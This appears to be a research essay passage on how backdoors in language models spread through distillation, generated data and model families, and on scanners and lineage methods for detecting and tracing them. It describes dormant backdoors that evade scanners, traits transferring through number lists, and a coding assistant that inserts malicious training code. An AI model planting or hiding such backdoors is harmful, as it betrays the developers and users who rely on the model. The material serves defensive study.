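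*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods. The teachers refused almost every request that contained a trigger. The students learned from the teachers' responses to 3,000 ordinary prompts, which did not demonstrate the backdoor. The table shows the percentage of triggered requests each student refused, for the trigger that transferred best.

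| Student | Before training | After training on text | After training on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, same model as its teacher | 0 | 3 | 69 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, smaller than its teacher | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemma 4B, same model as its teacher | 1.5 | 1.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemma 2B, smaller than its teacher | 1.5 | 0 | 56.5 |

Students that learned from text acquired essentially none of the backdoor, while those that learned from probabilities acquired a large part of it, even when they were smaller models from the same product family. The trigger in this comparison consisted of common words, such as "name" and "many". With three rarer triggers, the students that learned from probabilities refused between 7% and 46% of triggered requests. Most of these results come from a single training run, so repeating the experiment could change the exact figures.

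A backdoor can pass from one model to another through text, if there is enough of it. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then had the model write lists of numbers, with no names or French, and trained fresh copies of Qwen3.5-9B on them.

Three students were trained on the teachers' probabilities for about 90,000 lists. On average, they answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, with individual students ranging from 15% to 39%. They never did so on prompts with male names or no names. The teachers answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with female names, so retention was about 0.25.

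Another student trained only on the numbers in 4.5 million lists. It peaked at 17% and ended training at 8.5%, and it gave its first French answers only after about 3.4 million examples. Mansurov and colleagues used 3,000 examples, which may be why they found no transfer through text, although the two groups also used different models and backdoors.

These results begin to fill the gap in the distillation experiments, but they don't give one survival probability for every kind of generated data. Someone who deliberately distills an infected open model can use its output probabilities, and the new model may inherit much of the backdoor. Text collected from the web normally comes without those probabilities, and one infected model's output will be a tiny part of the collection.

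R₀ is 2.62 in Wang's baseline scenario. If the chance of completing a full round, from model to data and back to a model, were a fraction f of the chance in that scenario, R₀ would be roughly 2.62√f, which is below 1 when f is less than about 15%. With ordinary backdoors, fewer than one generated answer in 200 contained any of the attacker's material, and even Dubiński and colleagues' student, which learned only from an infected teacher's output, reached at most 17%. On this evidence, an ordinary backdoor is unlikely to sustain itself through web text, although one designed to spread might.

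Infection may also spread through code. In *The H-Elena Trojan Virus to Infect Model Weights*, Tejedor, Zuheros and colleagues (2025) describe a coding assistant that can insert malicious instructions when a developer asks it for code to train a model. If the developer runs that code, the new model may become infected too. The assistant doesn't have to be an ancestor of the new model, so a family tree would not show the link.

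### Does the student need the same base?

If hidden traits pass only between models with the same base, data generated by a model can infect its relatives but not models from other families. In the original experiments on subliminal learning, by Cloud and colleagues, a preference for owls passed between copies of one model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues saw the same pattern with letter counting. Text from a Qwen model trained on this task made another copy of that model better at it but had no effect on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano.

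Later work suggests that a shared base makes transfer much stronger but isn't always necessary. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats generated a million lists of numbers. A second Qwen model trained on them named the cat as its favourite animal in 57–80% of its answers. A Llama model trained on the same lists did so in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training. Each setting had only one training run, but a smaller experiment with two runs per model showed the same difference.

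Ordinary language seems to carry traits between families more easily than numbers do. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found that hidden preferences passed through short written answers to models from several other families, though the strength varied greatly. The effect depended on the proportion of affected text in the training data and not on the total amount. If this also holds for much larger collections, text from one infected model would have little effect once a developer mixed it with text from everywhere else. (Clarke and colleagues' experiments are a warning here, because in them clean data of a similar kind made a hidden behaviour stronger.)

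The most plausible loop is therefore inside a model family. Suppose a company trains the next version of its base model on text from models that other people derived from the current version. If it continues training the existing weights instead of starting from scratch, the teachers and the student share a base, which favours transfer. Even then, the company would probably take text from only a few derived models, so the calculation for a hub that thousands of leaves can reinfect would not apply.

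The assumption that recovered models can be reinfected fails for copied weights, except when an owner brings infected weights back in, for example by merging. Adapters can be reinfected by their base but can't infect it, so they can't sustain an infection on their own. Of these routes, only generated data could. For ordinary backdoors, it seems too weak to do this unless developers train on an infected model's probabilities or on very large amounts of its text.

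### How the choice of links can create a threshold

An epidemic model can produce a high R₀ because it includes too many links. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulates what happens when somebody compromises a company that sells AI services to banks, using synthetic data on 60 vendors and 220 banks. In the simulation, an infected vendor can infect any other vendor that shares at least one bank with it.

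This rule creates a very dense network. The average bank uses about 11 vendors, and a bank with 11 vendors links 55 pairs of them. Many of these pairs also share other banks, but the average vendor still has links to about 41 of the other 59. Leytes assumes that an infected vendor has a 10% chance of infecting each linked vendor per step and an 18% chance of recovering, which gives

R₀ = 0.10 × 41 / 0.18 ≈ 22.8

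The formula counts repeated infections of the same vendor. At these rates, an infected vendor has about a 38% chance of infecting a given neighbour before recovering, so a better estimate of the number of different vendors it infects is about 16, which is still far above the threshold.

But a shared client doesn't normally give one vendor access to another's systems. A bank might buy fraud detection from one company and credit scoring from another without connecting the two. Leytes acknowledges that real attacks would depend on shared code and shared login systems. If fewer than about one in 16 links could carry an infection, each infected vendor would infect fewer than one other on average, and the epidemic among vendors would die out.

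Treating sibling models as contacts caused the same kind of error in the 0.16% threshold for Hugging Face. In both cases, two nodes that depend on the same third node get a direct link, whether or not anything can travel between them.

A compromised vendor could still do widespread damage without an epidemic among vendors. The largest vendor in the simulation serves 194 of the 220 banks (88%), so an attack on it could affect all 194 directly, even with an R₀ of zero.

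## Which base models are critical, and what checking them would achieve

An organisation that can inspect only a few base models for backdoors needs a way to decide which matter most. It could rank them by the number of models derived directly from them, by the size of their families, or by their reach, which discounts each generation by the chance that the backdoor survives. It could also count users instead of models. These measures rank some of the best-known models on Hugging Face quite differently.

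### Ranking by number of models

The table below uses Chen and colleagues' counts from June 2025. These counts don't separate grandchildren from later generations, so the reach figures are upper limits that count every indirect descendant as a grandchild. They also don't account for merges.

| Root base model | Derived models | Reach at s = 0.5 | Reach at s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 32,553 | 16,300 | 29,300 |
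| FLUX.1-dev | 32,324 | 16,100 | 29,100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13,724 | 4,430 | 11,500 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 11,186 | 3,800 | 9,400 |
| Gemma 7B | 9,870 | 4,860 | 8,900 |
| DistilBERT | 9,509 | 4,680 | 8,500 |

Qwen1.5-0.5B ranks first in every column, but the order of the models below it depends on s. Llama 3.1 8B has a much larger family than Gemma 7B, but most of that family is at least two generations from the root, so Llama 3.1 8B has a smaller reach at s = 0.5. It can overtake Gemma 7B only if s is above about 0.6. In the experiments on small language models, ordinary backdoors kept about 40% of their strength after one round of fine-tuning, and some of those built to persist kept nearly all of it. Gemma 7B would therefore be more critical than Llama 3.1 8B for an ordinary backdoor, but Llama 3.1 8B might be more critical for a persistent one.

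### Ranking by use

To count users, we can weight each model by its downloads. If u₀ is the number of downloads of the base model itself, uᵢ the number for derived model i and dᵢ the number of generations between them, the expected number of affected downloads is

u₀ + Σ uᵢ s^dᵢ

The first term is usually much larger than the rest. In Chen and colleagues' data, the models with a parent or child have about 1.5 billion downloads in total. Derived models account for 270 million of these, which leaves about 1.2 billion for the 25,184 roots. The average root therefore has roughly 49,000 downloads, and the average derived model has about 500.

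If every root had a backdoor that never survived adaptation, it would affect those 1.2 billion downloads. If it always survived, it would affect all 1.5 billion. Across the whole platform, then, the survival probability changes the number of affected downloads by less than a quarter, although it can make an enormous difference to the number of infected models. (The split is not exact, because people who run an adapter also download its parent.)

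Weighting by downloads can also reverse the order of two families. Chen and colleagues don't list downloads for individual models. Suppose that models derived from Qwen1.5-0.5B have 10 downloads each, which is plausible if scripts uploaded most of them, and that models derived from Llama 3.1 8B have the average of 500. At s = 0.5, a backdoor in the Qwen model would then affect about 163,000 downloads of derived models, and one in the Llama model would affect up to 2.2 million.

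### The chance that someone has poisoned the model

The expected harm from a backdoor in a base model is the chance that the model has one multiplied by the harm it would do. A model with millions of users therefore poses little danger if nobody can tamper with it.

Suppose a backdoor in a famous company's base model would affect a million people, and a backdoor in a hobbyist's fine-tuned version, which many others merge into their own models, would affect 20,000. The hobbyist's model is the greater risk if it is more than 50 times as likely to have a backdoor. That is possible, because an attacker might need only one person's password to replace the hobbyist's file, or the hobbyist might be the attacker.

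Large companies are still within attackers' reach, however. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train language models on text from the public internet, so an attacker can try to poison a model by publishing documents, without breaking into the company. It cites a 2025 study by Souly and others in which the number of poisoned examples needed hardly increased with model size.

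A merged model can inherit a backdoor from any of its parents. If it has five unrelated parents, each with a 1% chance of having a backdoor, and s is 0.5, the chance that it inherits at least one is about 2.5%.

All of these probabilities are guesses, because there is no confirmed case in a popular model to estimate them from. It makes sense to rank models by affected use first, and then ask how much higher a lower-ranked model's probability of being poisoned would have to be to move it to the top.

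### Vaccinating hubs and checking roots

In a network of mutual contact, the case for protecting hubs first is very strong. Vaccinating a random share g of the population lowers the effective infection rate from λ to λ(1 − g), so in mean-field theory an SIS disease dies out only if

λ(1 − g) < ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩

Large hubs push the right-hand side towards zero, so g has to be close to 1. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated this with λ = 0.25 in *Immunization of complex networks* (2002). When all nodes had similar degrees, the infection died out once about 38.5% of them were immune. In a network with a power-law exponent of 3, random immunization reduced the infection only slowly and would have ended it only if almost every node were immune. Immunizing the nodes with the most links first ended it once about 16% of nodes were immune.

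The same thing happens in the town of 10,000 where 1,000 residents have 33 contacts and the rest have 3. Suppose every contact passes on the disease. A person who catches it has 18.5 other contacts on average, so random vaccination would have to cover about 95% of the town to bring the average number of people each case infects below 1. Vaccinating only the 1,000 hubs would also be enough. Everyone else has two contacts besides the one who infected them, and only 45% of links lead to someone who isn't a hub, so each case would infect 0.9 people on average.

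This strategy normally requires a map of the network, and Pastor-Satorras and colleagues note that real maps are usually incomplete. In *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (2003), Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham proposed a method that works without a map, which is to pick people at random and vaccinate a random contact of each. In the town, that contact is a hub 55% of the time, compared with 10% for a resident picked directly. For power-law networks with exponents between 2 and 3, they calculated that this method lowers the share that must be immune from nearly 100% to about 25%.

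The equivalent on Hugging Face would be to pick a random derived model and check its parent, which would be one of the ten most popular parents about 30% of the time. But the declared links already show which models have the most children, so the hubs are fairly easy to find.

A more important difference is that vaccinating the hubs in a contact network also protects unvaccinated people, wherever the disease starts, because most long routes pass through a hub. Checking the root of a family tree protects all its descendants, but only against flaws already in the root. In IBM's Granite family, for example, checking the root would not find a backdoor planted in one of the two derived models from which most of the others descend.

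Flaws that start below the root may be common. Among Hugging Face models that were flagged for unsafe files and named a parent, 98% had a parent with no flag. Checking only the roots would have missed nearly all of these cases, though backdoors in weights may follow a different pattern.

Blocking every recorded route of inheritance would require checking every model that has at least one child. In June 2025 there were 49,648 such models (the 25,184 roots and 24,464 derived models), or 2.7% of the models on the platform. Any remaining flaws would be in models without children, where they could harm only those models' own users.

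Checking also differs from vaccination because it applies to only one version of a file. If the owner uploads new weights the next day, the result doesn't cover them, and adapters that don't specify a version will load them anyway. A certificate of inspection would have to identify the exact version, and users would have to load that version.

### What backdoor scanners can find

Checking a model is useful only if the check can find a backdoor. In 2019, the US intelligence research agency IARPA launched a programme on this problem, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Methods that look for statistical oddities in the weights were fast but became much less effective on large, complex models. Methods that search for the trigger did better but needed far more computing power. Reese and colleagues call today's very large models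 an "unsolved security challenge".

They also found that models can develop something like a backdoor by accident. If a model's training images show cows mainly on grass, it may learn to rely on the grass to recognize cows, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut. A scanner may therefore flag a model that nobody has tampered with.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner for language models in February 2026, less than two weeks after that report. It relies on the tendency of models to memorize some of their training examples:

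1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and collects 510 pieces of text that the model generates. In a backdoored model, these often include training examples with the trigger in them.
2. It picks out strings that keep recurring.
3. It adds each string to ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to make the answers more predictable and very different from the usual ones, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
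4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes what the model writes.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and five of six that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on many of the models backdoored to repeat the fixed sentence. The table shows the percentage of backdoors that each scanner found.

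| Model | Number of infected models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83 | Did not finish | 67 |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67 | 43 | 0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100 | 92 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83 | 77 | 42 |

Both earlier scanners did worse than their inventors had reported, and ICLScan found these backdoors only when it already knew the attacker's intended output.

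The 88% detection rate comes from tests on 41 backdoors that all had the same trigger and the same output. This is evidence that the scanner works across different models, but much weaker evidence that it works on different backdoors. The rate also rests on the assumption that the attacker used supervised fine-tuning, so it may not apply to a root that someone poisoned through web text during its first training. Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss some other types of backdoor. It has not tested the scanner on models that handle images, so the scanner is unproven on a family such as FLUX.1-dev's.

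The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but the true rate could still be as high as about 20%, and even a low rate would matter in a large search. Suppose someone scanned all 49,648 models with children, one in a thousand had a backdoor, and the scanner had a false-alarm rate of 1%. It would find about 44 of the 50 backdoors and also flag nearly 500 clean models. Recovering the trigger helps in checking flagged models, because an investigator can try it and see what the model does.

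### Comparing a model with its parent

Some newer methods examine how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model uses a one-page summary of the change to classify it as suspicious or not. In one test on models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, it flagged all nine backdoored updates at each size and none of the 27 clean ones. In another experiment, it missed seven backdoors and raised 12 false alarms. Five of the seven came from training data in which only 4% of the examples were poisoned, which left just one or two lines of evidence in the summary.

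*Watch the Weights* (2025), by Zhong and Raghunathan, uses the change in weights to monitor a model while people use it. On 11 versions of models with a BadNet backdoor, the method flagged every prompt that contained the trigger and fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts.

These methods miss an inherited backdoor if fine-tuning leaves it unchanged, because the difference between parent and child then contains no trace of it. They also don't work on a root, which has no parent to compare it with. They would be most useful together with a separate check of the root, which would look for backdoors present from the start, while comparisons at each later step would look for new ones.

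Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searches a fine-tuned model's weights for the trigger without running the model. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. But the two models used, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, are tiny by current standards, and Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis deteriorates as models grow. Khilar also reports that an attacker who knows the method can train a model to evade it.

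In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) describe a method that might suit roots better. They train a trusted model, which may belong to a different family, to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its response to a trigger that was not in those prompts. They then run both models on a further 5,180 prompts and look for those where the two differ most.

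In one case, Haselhorst and colleagues had trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. Prompts related to the trigger ranked high on the list, scoring 0.78 on a scale where a perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one got 0.18. On a backdoor with a fixed trigger word, the score was only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random ranking. The result is only a list of suspicious topics, and a person still has to investigate whether the model has a backdoor. The result also depends on having prompts close to the trigger, and the researchers had deliberately included a few in the test set.

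They also tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor of their own and found only weak signs that the model had memorized its poisoned training data. This is a useful warning, because the scanner can only recover triggers that the model leaks.

### When a clean result means little

A scanner that looks for changes in behaviour will find little if the backdoor stays dormant until someone adapts the model, as in the attack on image models in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026).

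Suppose 1% of popular base models have a backdoor. If a scanner finds 88% of backdoors and gives no false alarms, a model that passes the scan has a 0.12% chance of having one. If half of all backdoors are dormant, and the scanner misses all of these but still finds 88% of the rest, the chance is 0.56%. Nobody knows what share of real backdoors would be dormant, but an attacker who expects a scan has a good reason to choose a dormant one.

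One response is to fine-tune, quantize or merge a few copies of the root in typical ways and scan those too. This might work well against an attack that becomes active after almost any adaptation, but it would work less well against one that depends on particular data or settings, as FAB did in the experiments on language models. None of the scanner studies above reports a detection rate for this procedure.

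Reese and colleagues report that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that the model is clean, so correctly detecting one solves only part of the problem. For a root base model, the safest remedy may be to withdraw it or return to a version from before the tampering, if one exists.

### Finding the descendants after a discovery

If someone finds a backdoor in a popular base model, the next problem is warning the people who use models derived from it. In Chen and colleagues' hand-checked sample, uploaders had declared a parent for only 69% of the derived models. Of the 177 links they declared, 172 (about 97%) were correct.

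These gaps compound over generations, because one missing link hides everything below it. If links are missing at random, a search down from the root finds 69% of the root's children, 47% of its grandchildren and 32% of its great-grandchildren. In a family with 20 children, 60 grandchildren and 120 great-grandchildren, the search would find about 80 of the 200 descendants.

A missing link near the root is especially damaging. Google didn't list Gemma 2B as the parent of Gemma 2B-it, its instruction-tuned version, so anyone following declared links from Gemma 2B would have missed Gemma 2B-it and everything made from it. Some gaps arise because Hugging Face has no label for models that were only converted to another file format.

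### Reconstructing missing links

Fine-tuning usually leaves a child model's weights close to its parent's. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* tested a method based on the distance between weights on 25 small family trees. The method recovered every link, but not which model was the parent. Anyone can make this comparison for public models on Hugging Face by downloading their weights. The direction of the links matters less if the infected model is a known root, since every other model in the tree is its descendant. If the backdoor started further down, investigators need the direction to tell the infected model's parent from its children.

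The paper's own method, TRACE, infers the direction of descent without seeing the weights, using only the probabilities that each model assigns to given pieces of text. Suppose someone fine-tunes a base model on mathematics and then fine-tunes the result on translation. The final model assigns clearly higher probabilities than the mathematics model only to the translation examples, but clearly higher probabilities than the original base to the examples from both subjects. Compared with a model from another branch, it does better on some subjects and worse on others. Only the true parent should differ from the child by one clear improvement, so TRACE searches for the tree that best fits this pattern.

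The main version of TRACE identified the correct parent for 74% of models when it had some of the actual training examples, and for 56% when it had only similar ones. Assuming that every model came directly from the root would have been right for 32%. People tracing a backdoor would usually lack the training examples, so 56% is the more realistic figure. The test was also easier than a real investigation because each tree had only seven or nine models, none of the models were merged, no intermediate model was missing, and the tasks the developers had used were known.

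Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, designed a test for disputes where somebody hides a model's parent or falsely claims to have made it. The test subtracts the child's weights from the supposed parent's, builds a third model from the difference, and checks whether the child and this third model together account for the parent's knowledge. A trusted authority needs both models' weights, the parent's starting weights and some test data, so the test suits a legal dispute better than a search through two million models.

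A model's relationship to its base model can remain detectable even after another company has trained it further and renamed it. In August 2026, Cisco and its research partner VAIL studied Nvidia's Nemotron models, some of which Nvidia had openly built from Alibaba's Qwen. Cisco compared the models' weights and VAIL compared their behaviour. Qwen models made up 12.0% of Cisco's collection of 184 models but 20.9% of the closest matches to the Qwen-based Nemotrons, or 1.74 times their share of the collection. In VAIL's collection of 1,159 models, the figures were 14.9% and 28.1%, a ratio of 1.89.

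Two independent methods therefore found the relationship that Nvidia had documented. But with both methods, more than 70% of the closest matches were not Qwen models, so the closest match could not reliably identify an individual model's parent. Cisco treats similarity as a reason to investigate, not proof, because models can also resemble each other if their developers used the same data or the same teacher model.

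Once investigators know the trigger, a platform could try it on every language model it hosts, or at least on those with the same architecture as the infected one, and see which respond. That would also find infected models with no declared parent. The trigger might not have to be exact, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often activated the backdoor. But a descendant in which the backdoor is dormant would not respond, and its family links might be the only reason to suspect it.
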